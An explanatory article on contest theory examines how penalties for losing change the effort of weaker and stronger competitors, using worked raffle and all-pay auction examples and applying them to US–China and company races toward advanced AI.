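# How penalties for losing affect weaker competitors in contests and AI races

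## What is the discouragement effect, and why might a penalty for losing weaken it?

Economists use the word "contest" for a competition in which each side spends resources to win and does not get them back if it loses, such as an election campaign, lawsuit, war or patent race. An ordinary auction is different because losing bidders keep their money. Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee (2023), in *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests*, add that each side's chance of success rises with its own spending relative to everyone else's. Economists call whatever a competitor spends "effort", whether that is training hours, legal fees, soldiers or computer chips.

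Competitors are seldom equal. The leader finds effort easier, has more money or has made more progress than the laggard. The discouragement effect is the fall in the laggard's effort, and often in the leader's as well, that results from this inequality. Sports organisers worry enough about lopsided competition to burden stronger competitors. Chowdhury and colleagues mention the handicaps of high-ranking golfers and the extra weight that favourites carry in horse races. The same idea appears in arguments about artificial intelligence, where some people expect a large lead to give the leader time for safety. Whether a large lead has that effect depends partly on what happens to the loser.

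### Two kinds of contest

Theorists mostly study two forms of contest. In an all-pay auction, the side with the greatest effort always wins. A 100-metre sprint is close to this, since a hundredth of a second can decide it and the runner-up cannot recover the effort spent training. In a lottery contest, also called a Tullock contest after the economist Gordon Tullock, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. In a raffle, for example, someone who buys thirty of the hundred tickets has a thirty per cent chance of winning, and someone with a single ticket can still win.

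Most real rivalries are somewhere in between. A company that spends twice as much on research as its rival will probably finish first, but it isn't certain to.

### Why the weaker side gives up

Suppose Ann and Ben enter a raffle for $16. If tickets cost each of them $1, each does best to buy four. If Ben's tickets cost $3 instead, his best choice drops to one, because each ticket costs him more but the prize is the same. Ann then does best to stop at three. She already holds most of the tickets, so a fourth would cost $1 and add only about 80 cents to her expected winnings. The weaker competitor cuts back because of his disadvantage, and the stronger one cuts back in response. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024), a study of darts players, describes this two-step story as the common wisdom of the field.

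Ben does worse if the larger effort always wins. He will never spend more than $16, the value of the prize, which buys him a little over five units of effort. Ann can match that for a little over $5, so Ben does best to stay out of the contest about two-thirds of the time.

In a race that unfolds over time, falling behind can discourage a competitor, which makes it fall further behind. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, trace this idea to 1980s models of patent races, in which firms watch and respond to each other's progress. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) shows that in a tug-of-war, where a side wins by getting enough battles ahead, the leader's chance of winning overall approaches certainty as its lead grows. The laggard concedes battles, which the leader then wins easily. In *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), the follower also drops out once the lead is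 substantial, but before that it will try almost any gamble to catch up.

The discouragement effect is less well established than its popularity suggests. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, examined the widely used models of one-shot contests and found only one, in a couple of equivalent versions, that fits the standard account exactly. In others, the weaker player makes less effort and the stronger one makes more, sometimes by so much that total effort rises. The result depends heavily on what counts as making the players unequal, as the raffle illustrates. Raising Ben's price from $1 to $3 makes him unequal to Ann, but it also raises the average ticket price. Comparing this with a raffle in which both pay $2 keeps the average the same. When both pay $2, each buys two tickets, for a total of four. With prices of $1 and $3, the total is still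 four, but Ann buys three and Ben buys one, so by this measure inequality encourages Ann and discourages Ben.

Evidence from sport is mixed too. Drugov and Ryvkin cite studies in which golfers and chess players do worse when a superstar is in the field, and others in which sprinters and swimmers do better. In the laboratory experiment behind *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, people invested less against a stronger opponent than against an equal, but they invested as much against a weaker opponent as against an equal. *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025), another experiment, found that a head start lowered later bids only once it was fairly large, and then by less than theory predicts. There is therefore reasonable support for the claim that a competitor who is far behind tries less. There is much less support for the claim that the leader then eases off, which the hopes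 for AI safety depend on.

### From a large lead to safety

Three terms recur in the argument about AI. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people can, which is roughly the definition in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Superintelligence would outdo the best human experts at practically everything. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes something close to it, a model that surpasses human scientists in every domain. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all the others and keep doing so. Whether AI could give any state such a lead is disputed.

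*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a formal model of the link between a large lead and safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and a team can speed up by skimping on precautions. The fastest team wins, and the fewer precautions it took, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable one always wins, and the further ahead it is of the second, the more precautions it takes. The second team is discouraged from overtaking because it would have to drop so many of its own precautions that winning would no longer be worth the danger. In this model, going faster adds risk rather than expense, but the second team's reasoning is the same as Ben's.

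In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's precautions depend on enmity as well as the size of its lead. Enmity is how bad a rival's success is for a team, and it ranges from not caring who builds the AI to finding a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Doubling enmity halves the precautions that a given lead supports, unless the lead is so large that the leader can take every precaution anyway. The harm of losing was therefore part of the argument from early on, though later accounts tend to leave it out.

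In policy debates, the argument is usually about the United States and China. Shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, told the newsletter ChinaTalk that basically nothing would stop two evenly matched countries from pushing ahead. If the United States had a two-year lead, he suggested, "maybe we can spend six months" of it making sure the systems are safe. He wanted to create that lead with export controls on chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the same case at greater length. The company estimates that the best American systems are at least several months ahead and hopes to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It warns that in a neck-and-neck race, firms would feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures and governments would hesitate to regulate.

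These arguments involve two claims that people tend to conflate. The first is that a lead acts as a buffer, so a leader who gives up six months of a two-year lead is still ahead. The second is the discouragement effect, in which the laggard slows down because it has no hope of winning. Amodei's arithmetic relies only on the buffer. So does Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which starts from a roughly tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps one or two per cent.

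But how long a leader's buffer lasts depends on what the laggard does. Six months of caution use up six months of the lead only if the rival keeps to its present pace. The leader has more time than it thought if the rival slows down, and less if the rival responds to falling behind by putting in everything it has. Company heads also tie restraint to what their competitors do. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Hassabis said he thought so, and Amodei agreed.

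### What the loser stands to lose

Giving up on the raffle is attractive to Ben because he loses nothing if he buys no ticket. Contest models commonly let competitors give up without loss too, because they set the loser's payoff at zero, apart from the effort already spent.

A state or company that loses may end up worse off than when it started. The winner could dominate a losing state, and a rival's AI could replace a losing company's main product. *Against racing to AGI*, a forum post that opposes the race, quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who believes that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in it. Americans mostly take this as a reason to stay ahead. *Please don't win the AI race* asks its American readers to imagine that China is ahead, with public models that seem about six months beyond the American ones and unreleased work they can't see clearly. Few people who accept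 Aschenbrenner's premise would then advise the United States to give up to save money. If Chinese leaders see an American victory in a similar way, they probably have little reason to give up either.

Models of contests can set the loser's payoff to zero even when losing carries a penalty, provided they raise the winner's prize to match. Baranski and Goel (2025), in *The effect of competition in contests*, point out that subtracting the lowest prize from every prize leaves the competitors' strategic problem unchanged. A contest that gives the winner 100 and takes 300 from the loser is therefore the same game as one that gives the winner 400 and the loser nothing. Applying the theory to AI goes wrong when someone counts the winner's gain but omits the loser's penalty.

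The number that counts is the stake: the value of winning minus the value of losing. Suppose a laggard could raise its chance of victory by ten percentage points at a cost of 20. With a stake of 100 those points are worth 10, and it should save its money. With a stake of 400 they are worth 40, and it should pay. Nothing about its abilities has changed. Where the stake includes the competitor's own survival as an independent state, regime or firm, it is an existential stake. (The phrase "existential risk" usually refers to humanity as a whole, which is another matter.)

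People often confuse four kinds of loss when they discuss AI races. A search company whose existing business is worth $300 billion might spend $20 billion trying to build AGI first, hoping to win a new market worth $100 billion. If a rival gets there first and takes the new market, the company has missed a $100 billion prize it never owned. The $20 billion is the cost of effort, which is gone whoever wins but which the company could have avoided by not competing. If the rival's AI also wipes out the search business, the $300 billion is a loser penalty, a loss imposed on the defeated side beyond the effort it has spent. If somebody's AI escapes control and ruins everyone, including the winner, that is a shared disaster.

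These losses affect effort differently. The missed prize and the loser penalty both add to the stake, which is a reason to try harder, while the cost of effort is a reason to try less. A shared disaster is a reason for all sides to slow down, and if it would be equally likely and equally bad whoever won, it gives the company no reason to prefer winning. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, another forum post, warns that the first state with a sufficiently powerful AGI would threaten the existence of all others "whether through coercion or accidental loss of control". Fear of coercion, a loser penalty, gives a government reason to hurry, while fear of loss of control, a shared disaster, gives it reason to wait.

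Recent models of AI races usually separate some of these losses and omit the penalty. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a prize for the first to deploy AGI, an investment that the leader cannot recover and a catastrophe for the whole world. The follower's share of the market is close to zero, but there is no added penalty for losing. Gan combines a contest for a commercial prize with a catastrophe that destroys every lab's stake. In his illustrative scenario, three racing labs get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, compared with 69 under a common rule. Most of the pressure to go that fast comes from the contest, which has a prize but no penalty. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft about races between states, is closer to the objection because it includes a loss for the side that does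 not get there first. In its model, a laggard is less likely to take risks to catch up if it does not regard its opponent's victory as catastrophic.

None of this makes a laggard competitive, because a penalty usually applies to the leader too and raises the leader's stake as well. In the raffle where Ben pays $3 a ticket, fining whoever fails to win $16, even if they bought no ticket, doubles the gap between winning and losing from $16 to $32. Ben is less discouraged and buys two tickets instead of one, but Ann buys six instead of three, so his chance of winning is still one in four. Ann now has to spend twice as much to keep the same odds, and in an AI race that extra spending comes out of the margin that the leader was supposed to use for safety.

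## How does a penalty for losing change the effort each side makes?

The fine left Ben's chance of winning the raffle at one in four because it doubled both his stake and Ann's. A fine on Ben alone would have improved his chances. So would a fine on both of them if tickets had cost them the same and the only difference had been that Ben wanted the prize less. The algebra behind these claims shows which kinds of inequality a loser penalty can offset.

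### Stake and reach

Let v be the value of the prize, L the loser penalty and c the cost of a unit of effort. A competitor that makes x units of effort ends up with v − cx if it wins and −L − cx if it loses. The effort costs the same in both cases, so the stake, S, is v + L. The penalty here is unavoidable, meaning that it falls on whoever does not win, including those who never competed. (Things change if a competitor can escape the penalty by quitting, or cannot afford the effort it would like to make.)

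A competitor's reach is its stake divided by its unit cost, or r = S/c. Siegel (2008), in *All-Pay Contests*, uses the term for the most effort a player would be willing to make if that effort were certain to win. A competitor with a prize of 10, a penalty of 10 and a unit cost of 2 has a reach of (10 + 10)/2 = 10 units. Making that much effort costs 20 and winning brings in 10, so the competitor ends up 10 worse off. Making no effort and paying the penalty also leaves it 10 worse off, so it would rather lose than make more than ten units of effort.

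Two competitors with the same reach choose their efforts in the same way, even if one has more ability and the other has more at stake. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) explain in *The all-pay auction with complete information* that multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same number doesn't change its best choice of effort. Halving a player's unit cost therefore has the same effect on its effort as doubling its stake. This means a penalty for losing can make up for a lack of ability, at least as far as effort is concerned.

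In the main example below, two companies compete for a prize worth 10 to each. A unit of effort costs the leader 1 and the laggard 2. With no penalty for losing, the leader's reach, the most effort that winning would justify, is ten units, and the laggard's is five.

### When the greatest effort always wins

Suppose first that the contest is an all-pay auction and that the leader makes three units of effort. The laggard can win by making slightly more than three, which costs it just over 6 for a prize of 10. The leader then does better by going slightly higher, and the two outbid each other until they reach five units. At that point the laggard would be spending the whole value of the prize, so it drops back to zero. But the leader, now unopposed, is wasting nearly all of its five units and should cut back to almost nothing, which lets the laggard win with little effort again.

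No pair of fixed efforts is stable, so each side chooses its effort at random, with definite probabilities. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. In practice, the sides don't need to randomize deliberately if neither can tell how much the other is spending, as when rival research programmes keep their budgets secret.

A player will mix between several levels of effort only if they all leave it equally well off, since otherwise it would always pick the best one. The laggard never goes above five units, so the leader has no reason to either. Within that range, each extra unit costs the laggard 2, so it must raise the laggard's chance of winning the prize of 10 by 20 percentage points. This happens only if the leader is equally likely to choose any effort between zero and five, so that each extra unit beats another fifth of the leader's possible choices. The leader's average effort is therefore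 2.5.

An extra unit of effort costs the leader only 1, so it has to add only 10 percentage points to the leader's chance of winning. Over five units that adds up to 50 points, so the laggard makes a positive effort 50 per cent of the time and no effort otherwise. It can't favour a particular positive effort instead, because the leader would beat it by going slightly higher. When the laggard does compete, its effort is spread between zero and five just as the leader's is, so it wins half of those contests. Overall it wins a quarter of the time, and its average effort is 1.25.

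The same reasoning works for any stakes and costs. If r₁ is the larger reach and r₂ the smaller:

- The side with the smaller reach makes no effort with probability 1 − r₂/r₁.
- Expected effort is r₂/2 for the side with the larger reach and r₂²/(2r₁) for the other.
- The side with the smaller reach wins with probability r₂/(2r₁).

If a third competitor has a smaller reach than the other two, it never makes any effort. Baye and colleagues credit the underlying result to Hillman and Riley (1989), who used it in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* to explain why so few groups lobby actively for a political favour and why they spend so little compared with its value.

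In these formulas, the leader's expected effort depends only on the laggard's reach. The leader makes enough effort to keep a possible challenge in check, and having more at stake itself does not make it try harder. The hopes for AI safety rely on the leader easing off in this way, and anything that extends the laggard's reach makes the leader ease off less.

### When effort only improves the odds

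Lottery contests are easier to solve because each side has a single best level of effort. Slightly more effort raises the chance of winning only slightly, and these gains shrink as effort grows, so each side increases its effort until adding more is no longer worthwhile.

Suppose the rival's effort is y and the total effort is T. One more unit of effort raises a competitor's chance of winning by about y/T², which is worth S × y/T². The competitor adds effort until this gain equals the unit cost c, so r × y = T², where r = S/c is the competitor's reach. Since T is the same for both sides, each side's reach multiplied by its rival's effort is also the same, so the two efforts are proportional to the two reaches. A side with reach rᵢ facing a rival with reach rⱼ therefore wins with probability rᵢ/(rᵢ + rⱼ) and exerts effort rᵢ²rⱼ/(rᵢ + rⱼ)².

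In the example, the leader makes about 2.22 units of effort and the laggard 1.11. Because the outcome depends partly on luck, the laggard always competes, and it wins a third of the time, compared with a quarter in the all-pay auction.

Drugov and Ryvkin note that total effort in this contest is half the harmonic mean of the two reaches, an average that falls closer to the smaller number. Extending the laggard's reach therefore adds more effort than extending the leader's by the same amount. Suppose the leader's reach is ten units and the laggard's is five, which gives a total effort of 3.33. Extending the laggard's reach to ten raises the total to 5, while extending the leader's to fifteen raises it only to 3.75.

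### Who bears the penalty

The table applies these formulas to the example. "Leader" always means the company with the lower unit cost, even where it no longer has the larger reach. Each pair lists the leader's figure first, then the laggard's.

| Penalty for losing | Reach | Average effort, all-pay auction | Laggard wins | Effort, lottery contest | Laggard wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 and 5 | 2.5 and 1.25 | 25% | 2.22 and 1.11 | 33% |
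| 10 on the laggard only | 10 and 10 | 5 and 5 | 50% | 2.5 and 2.5 | 50% |
| 10 on both | 20 and 10 | 5 and 2.5 | 25% | 4.44 and 2.22 | 33% |
| 30 on the laggard only | 10 and 20 | 2.5 and 5 | 75% | 2.22 and 4.44 | 67% |
| 10 on the leader only | 20 and 5 | 2.5 and 0.63 | 12.5% | 3.2 and 0.8 | 20% |

A penalty of 10 on the laggard alone doubles its stake to 20, which exactly offsets its doubled unit cost and puts the two sides at parity. In the all-pay auction, the laggard now always makes some effort, and its average effort quadruples. The leader's effort doubles, although its own prize, penalty and costs are unchanged. In the lottery contest, the leader raises its effort by only an eighth.

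If both sides face the penalty of 10, all efforts double. The laggard still makes no effort half the time in the all-pay auction, and its chance of winning is the same as with no penalty. Both depend on the ratio of the two reaches, which is still two to one.

A penalty of 30 on the laggard alone reverses the roles by making the laggard's reach twice the leader's. In the all-pay auction, the leader, though more efficient, gives up half the time, and the laggard wins three-quarters of contests. The laggard's average effort is no higher than with a penalty of 10, but it wins more often because the leader tries less. In the lottery contest, the laggard does try harder, and the leader again tries less.

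The last row might describe an established company defending its main business against a start-up that has little to lose. Here the penalty discourages the start-up further. In the all-pay auction, the start-up makes no effort three-quarters of the time and wins one contest in eight. *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations* (Nti, 1999) found the same pattern in a family of contests that includes the lottery contest. Raising the favourite's valuation of winning makes the favourite try harder and the underdog try less, while raising the underdog's valuation makes both try harder.

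A penalty can bring this laggard level with the leader only if defeat is sufficiently worse for the laggard than for the leader. A laggard that pays twice as much as the leader for each unit of effort needs twice the leader's stake to draw level, and one that pays ten times as much needs ten times the stake.

### Unequal prizes, unequal ability and head starts

An equal penalty for losing does change the odds when the two sides value the prize differently. Suppose each unit of effort costs either company 1, but the prize is worth 10 to the leader and only 5 to the laggard. With no penalty, their reaches are 10 and 5, as before. A penalty of 10 raises the stakes to 20 and 15, so the ratio of the laggard's reach to the leader's rises from 0.5 to 0.75. In the all-pay auction, the laggard now idles a quarter of the time rather than half, and its chance of winning rises from 25 to 37.5 per cent.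 With a penalty of 90, the ratio would be 0.95 and the laggard would hardly ever idle.

The result differs from the running example because the penalty is added to each side's stake, while ability determines what the stake is divided by. The penalty raises both stakes by the same amount, so a gap of 5 between the prizes matters less as the stakes grow. The effect of unequal ability doesn't shrink in this way. If the laggard's cost per unit of effort is twice the leader's, the penalty adds half as much to the laggard's reach as to the leader's, however large it is.

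In an AI race, the effect of a shared fear of subjugation therefore depends on why one state lags. If its government has invested little because it expects modest economic benefits, the fear could bring its effort close to its rival's. If it lags because each unit of computing power costs it twice as much as it costs its rival, the fear makes both states spend more but doesn't change their chances of winning.

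Dilution can also hurt the laggard. Suppose the laggard pays 2 per unit and values the prize at 20, while the leader pays 1 and values it at 10. Each has a reach of 10 units, because the laggard's higher value for the prize offsets its higher cost. A penalty of 10 on both raises the leader's reach to 20 units but the laggard's to only 15. Winning is now worth only one and a half times as much to the laggard as to the leader, rather than twice as much, which no longer offsets its higher cost.

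Competitors can also differ in how much progress they have already made. Siegel's model allows for head starts, and he shows that if one is very large, it can lead both sides to make no effort, even for a valuable prize. Suppose that two companies in an all-pay auction both pay 1 per unit of progress and value the prize at 10, but the leader begins 12 units ahead. The laggard would have to spend more than 12 to win a prize worth 10, so it doesn't try, and the leader wins without any further effort.

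A penalty of 10 on both sides raises the laggard's stake to 20, which makes a gap of twelve units worth closing. In equilibrium, the laggard now competes 40 per cent of the time and wins 32 per cent of the time. With larger penalties, its chance of winning approaches one half. A shared penalty therefore weakens a head start too, because the stake grows with the penalty while the gap remains a fixed amount of work. In AI, a lead measured in months of progress is more like a head start, while cheaper computing is more like an advantage in ability. When both sides fear defeat, a lead in months should therefore lose more of its deterrent effect than an advantage in computing.

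### What the laggard gets for its effort

In the all-pay auction, the laggard's extra effort leaves it no better off than accepting the penalty. The laggard mixes between effort levels that include zero, and all of them must give it the same expected payoff. With zero effort it is certain to lose and incur the penalty L, so its expected payoff is −L at every level it mixes between.

The laggard ends up at −10 on average whether the penalty applies to both sides or to the laggard alone. When both sides face a penalty of 10, the laggard has a 25 per cent chance of gaining 10 and a 75 per cent chance of losing 10, which averages out at −5. It also makes 2.5 units of effort at a cost of 2 each, which takes away another 5. When only the laggard faces the penalty, it wins half the time, so its gains and losses cancel out, but its five units of effort cost 10.

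The laggard does not always give up. If it were sure to, the leader would cut its own effort to almost nothing, and then even a small effort by the laggard would win. The leader has to keep up its effort to prevent this, which makes the laggard's efforts unprofitable on average.

A penalty on the laggard also hurts the leader. Siegel proves that in contests like this one, the stronger side's expected payoff is what it would have left after winning for certain with an effort equal to the weaker side's reach, the most effort that side would make to win. With no penalty, that is 10 − 5 = 5. A penalty of 10 on the laggard raises its reach from five units to ten, which reduces the leader's expected payoff to zero, whether or not the leader also faces a penalty. When both face the penalty, both would gain by halving their efforts, since the odds would stay the same, but neither can trust the other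 to do it.

The laggard's payoff is −L only as long as it has the smaller reach. With a penalty of 30 on the laggard alone, its expected payoff is still −10, because it can always make ten units of effort, the most the leader would ever make, which costs it 20 and wins it the prize of 10. Once a competitor can guarantee a win this way, a harsher penalty doesn't make it any worse off.

The laggard does better in a lottery contest, where its expected payoff is its stake times the square of its chance of winning, minus the penalty. With a penalty of 10 on both sides, its expected payoff is about −7.8, which is better than the −10 it would get by making no effort. The penalty still lowers its expected payoff by about 8.9, since it would have expected to gain 1.1 with no penalty.

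### More than two competitors

The formulas so far assume that each side knows the other's prize, penalty and costs. Moldovanu, Sela and Shi (2010), in *Carrots and Sticks*, study contests with any number of competitors, each of whom knows its own ability but only the distribution of everyone else's. Competitors are ranked by effort, and an organiser sets a reward or punishment for each place to maximise total effort. In the main model, competitors cannot quit.

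If the organiser has unlimited money, rewards can do anything punishments can, since raising every payoff by the same amount leaves the incentives unchanged. Rewards cost more, however, so the equivalence fails for an organiser with a limited budget. Punishments can also cost money, since a firm that dismisses its worst performers may have to compensate and replace them.

In Moldovanu and colleagues' model with two competitors, total effort equals the gap between the winner's and loser's payoffs multiplied by the expected ability of the weaker competitor. A unit of punishment for the loser therefore adds exactly as much effort as a unit of reward for the winner. Sela (2020), in *Reverse Contests*, where the aim is to discourage harmful output, finds the same equivalence for two players who have to take part, but finds that it does not hold with more players.

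Rewarding the best performer and punishing the worst put pressure on different competitors, so which draws more effort depends on how many of the competitors are strong. Moldovanu and colleagues show that if a unit of each costs the organiser the same, punishing only the worst performer draws more effort when the distribution of abilities is convex, meaning that strong competitors are more common than weak ones. Even a strong competitor then has to work to avoid last place, because its rivals are probably strong too. Rewarding only the best performer draws more effort when the distribution is concave, with weak competitors more common. This second result also requires an increasing hazard rate, a technical condition that rules out distributions with too long a tail of high abilities. When abilities are spread evenly, the two methods draw equal effort.

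Under their formula, either punishment or reward can draw more effort, depending on how abilities are distributed, and the difference need not be large. Suppose there are three competitors with abilities between 0 and 1, and the chance that a competitor's ability is below x is x². Three-quarters of competitors are then in the upper half of the range, and a punishment for last place draws a third more total effort than an equally large reward for first. If the chance is instead 2x − x², three-quarters are in the lower half, and the reward draws a tenth more than the punishment. Punishment seems to work better when luck affects who wins. *Optimal allocations of prizes and punishments in Tullock contests* shows that in lottery contests between identical competitors who cannot quit, a single punishment with no reward draws the most effort if rewards and punishments cost the same.

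A penalty for coming last affects effort differently from a penalty for everyone who fails to win. If AI left room for only one company to survive, the threat of bankruptcy would work like a bigger prize for the winner, however many companies were competing. A threat to bankrupt only the weakest of several companies would work like a penalty for coming last. If most of the companies were strong, it would draw out more total effort than the threat to all but one, even though fewer companies would fail.

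Moldovanu and colleagues also find that, when the size of each punishment is fixed and imposing it costs nothing, it is best to punish half the competitors if abilities are evenly spread. With ten competitors, their formula implies that threatening the bottom five draws nearly three times as much effort as threatening the bottom nine. Threatening only the last draws no more effort than threatening nine. When most competitors will be punished, even able ones have less reason to try, since they may work hard and still be punished. When only one will be, most can feel fairly safe with moderate effort. These results depend on everyone staying in the contest. *Punishment and Accuracy Level in Contests* (Wang, 2010) finds that a punishment drives the weakest competitors out when entry is voluntary.

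## When does a harsher penalty fail to make the weaker side compete?

In the examples so far, a penalty on the laggard never reduced its effort. But those examples assumed that the laggard had the resources for as much effort as it wanted to make, could not escape the penalty by quitting, and could compete with only a small effort. If any of these assumptions fails, a harsher penalty may achieve nothing or even make the laggard give up.

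### When the laggard has nothing more to spend

The same two companies compete in an all-pay auction for a prize of 10, and each unit of effort costs the leader 1 and the laggard 2. With no limit on effort, a penalty of 10 on the laggard for losing would double its reach from five units to ten. But suppose the laggard can make at most two units of effort, because it has run out of money or chips and nobody will supply more. Pastine and Pastine (2022), in *Equilibrium existence and expected payoffs in all-pay auctions with constraints*, extend Siegel's concept of reach by counting only the efforts a competitor can make. By this definition, the laggard's reach is two units with or without the penalty.

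The leader can guarantee a win with slightly more than two units, so it never goes higher. To represent this simply, the figures below assume that the leader wins if both sides make exactly two units of effort. Both sides still randomise, and *Simultaneous All-Pay Auctions with Budget Constraints* (Liu, Qin and Wang, 2025) works out the probabilities. As before, each extra unit must add 10 percentage points to the leader's chance of winning. Over two units that comes to 20 points, so the laggard must make a positive effort 20 per cent of the time and no effort otherwise. It averages one unit when it competes, so its expected effort is 0.2. This calculation does not depend on the laggard's own stake.

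The laggard's stake affects the leader's effort instead. With no penalty, each unit of the laggard's effort must again add 20 percentage points to its chance of winning to be worthwhile. The leader therefore picks a level at random between zero and two units 40 per cent of the time, with every level equally likely, and exerts the full two units the other 60 per cent, for an average of 1.6. A penalty of 10 raises the laggard's stake to 20, so 10 points per unit are now enough. If the leader didn't react, the laggard would go to its limit every time. The leader prevents this by exerting the full two units 80 per cent of the time, which raises its average to 1.8. The laggard tries no harder than before, and its chance of winning falls from 4 per cent to 2 per cent.

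The table applies the same formulas to some variations.

| Penalty for losing | Laggard's limit | Laggard's average effort | Leader's average effort | Laggard wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 10 on the laggard only | 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2% |
| 10 on both | 2 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1% |
| 10 on the laggard only | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 8% |
| 10 on the laggard only | None | 5 | 5 | 50% |

A penalty on both sides halves the laggard's effort when there is a limit, although the same penalty doubled it without one. The leader now has a stake of 20, so a unit of effort is worthwhile if it adds at least 5 percentage points to the leader's chance of winning, and the laggard competes only 10 per cent of the time.

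Doubling the laggard's limit quadruples its effort, so a harsher penalty could make it try much harder if fear of losing raises that limit. A frightened government, for example, can raise its limit by increasing taxes or taking engineers away from other work. But Pastine and Pastine show that a laggard gains nothing on average from a slightly higher limit, because the leader responds by trying harder. If competitors can invest in factories or credit before competing, they do best either to invest enough to become the stronger side or not to invest at all.

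If export controls make chips twice as expensive for a country, a larger stake can still make them worth buying. But if the country can't get more chips at any price, a larger stake has no effect unless the country finds a substitute, such as making its own chips or taking fewer precautions.

The laggard struggles because its limit is lower than the leader's. Liu and colleagues find that when two competitors have the same limit, less than half of what either would be willing to spend, both always reach it. If neither company could exceed two units, the laggard would make two and win half the time, even with no penalty for losing.

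### When quitting avoids the penalty

Suppose one country threatens to bomb the data centres of any rival that tries to overtake it in AI. The rival can avoid this penalty by not trying. But if it expects the winner to dominate everyone else, staying out doesn't protect it from being dominated.

Let p be the laggard's chance of winning if it competes, v the prize, L the loser penalty and C the cost of competing. Competing is worth pv − (1 − p)L − C on average. Quitting is worth −K, where K is the harm from conceding, such as lost territory or a worse trade deal.

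Suppose p is 25 per cent, v is 10, C is 1 and K is 2. If L is 2, competing is worth 2.5 − 1.5 − 1 = 0 and conceding is worth −2, so the laggard does better to compete. If L rises to 10, competing is worth 2.5 − 7.5 − 1 = −6 and conceding is still worth −2, so the laggard does better to concede. The chance of winning that the laggard needs to make competing worthwhile rises from about 8 per cent when L is 2 to more than 45 per cent when L is 10.

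Now suppose that quitters also suffer L, instead of K. When L is 2, competing is still worth 0 and quitting is worth −2. When L is 10, competing is worth −6 and quitting −10, so the advantage of competing grows from 2 to 4. If competing cost 4 instead of 1, the weaker side would quit when L is 2 but compete when L is 10.

If a competitor can avoid a penalty by staying out, each extra unit of it makes competing less attractive by 1 − p, where p is the chance of winning. An unavoidable penalty has the opposite effect, making competing more attractive by p per unit, because winning is the only way to escape it. For a laggard with a 10 per cent chance of winning, an avoidable penalty therefore discourages competing nine times as strongly as an unavoidable penalty of the same size encourages it.

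### Settling instead of competing

K depends on the terms the laggard can get. *Peace Through Side Payments* (2021) models deals in which one side pays the other to stay out of an all-pay auction. In one version, a competitor asks to be paid to withdraw. In every robust peaceful outcome, it asks for the lowest value that its opponent might place on winning.

Weaker players don't always settle, even when fighting is wasteful. *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict* (Herbst, Konrad and Morath, 2017) reports an experiment in which players of differing strength could bargain or fight. When a mediator proposed the terms, conflict was as likely between unequal players as between equal ones, and the weaker player started it more often, according to Goethe University Frankfurt's *The Role of Power Imbalance for the Emergence of Conflict*. When the players made their own demands, greater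 inequality led to more conflict, but in the agreements they reached, the weaker player often got almost all the gains from avoiding a fight. In an experiment by Sheremeta and co-authors, letting players settle by a random draw reduced conflict, even between very unequal players.

Some states are already settling instead of competing in AI. According to Chatham House, a British think tank, the United Arab Emirates gave up its hopes of full technological independence in return for privileged access to American AI. It had capital and energy to bargain with, and Chatham House considers it a valued partner rather than a vassal. The deal also spares it the cost and risk of developing its own systems.

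A weaker state may have to settle on vaguer terms. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* uses the name "Vassal's Wager" for the strategy of allying with a superpower and hoping that it wins the race to superintelligence. The ally also has to hope that the superpower keeps control of its AI and avoids a devastating war on the way. It then has to trust the winner to respect its sovereignty once the winner no longer needs its help, as *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* points out. If the winner doesn't, the ally has conceded without escaping the penalty. That paper recommends that middle powers, states with substantial resources but far less than the United States or China, instead agree among themselves to prevent superintelligence from being built.

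### When many competitors can stay out

When there are more than two potential competitors, a penalty they can avoid by staying out affects who enters as well as how hard entrants try. Thomas and Wang (2013), in *Optimal Punishment in Contests with Endogenous Entry*, study an all-pay auction with at least three potential competitors, each of whom knows its own ability but not the others'. The best performer wins a prize, and the worst performer among those who enter pays a penalty. Anyone who stays out receives no prize and pays no penalty.

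With three potential competitors, the weakest one that enters expects to lose to anyone else who does. It incurs the penalty for certain and wins the prize only if both others stay out, so it breaks even when the chance of that equals the penalty divided by the prize. If the penalty is a hundredth of the prize, this chance is one in a hundred, so each competitor stays out with probability one in ten. If the penalty is a quarter of the prize, each stays out with probability one in two, and if it equals the prize, everyone stays out.

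A small penalty makes the most able competitors work harder to avoid last place. Competitors of middle ability work less, because they now have fewer weak rivals to beat and still expect to lose to the strong ones. If the penalty is large enough, even the most able work less because so few rivals remain. Thomas and Wang find that any penalty lowers total effort when able competitors are relatively scarce. A penalty is more likely to raise the highest individual effort than total effort, because the most able competitors work harder in response.

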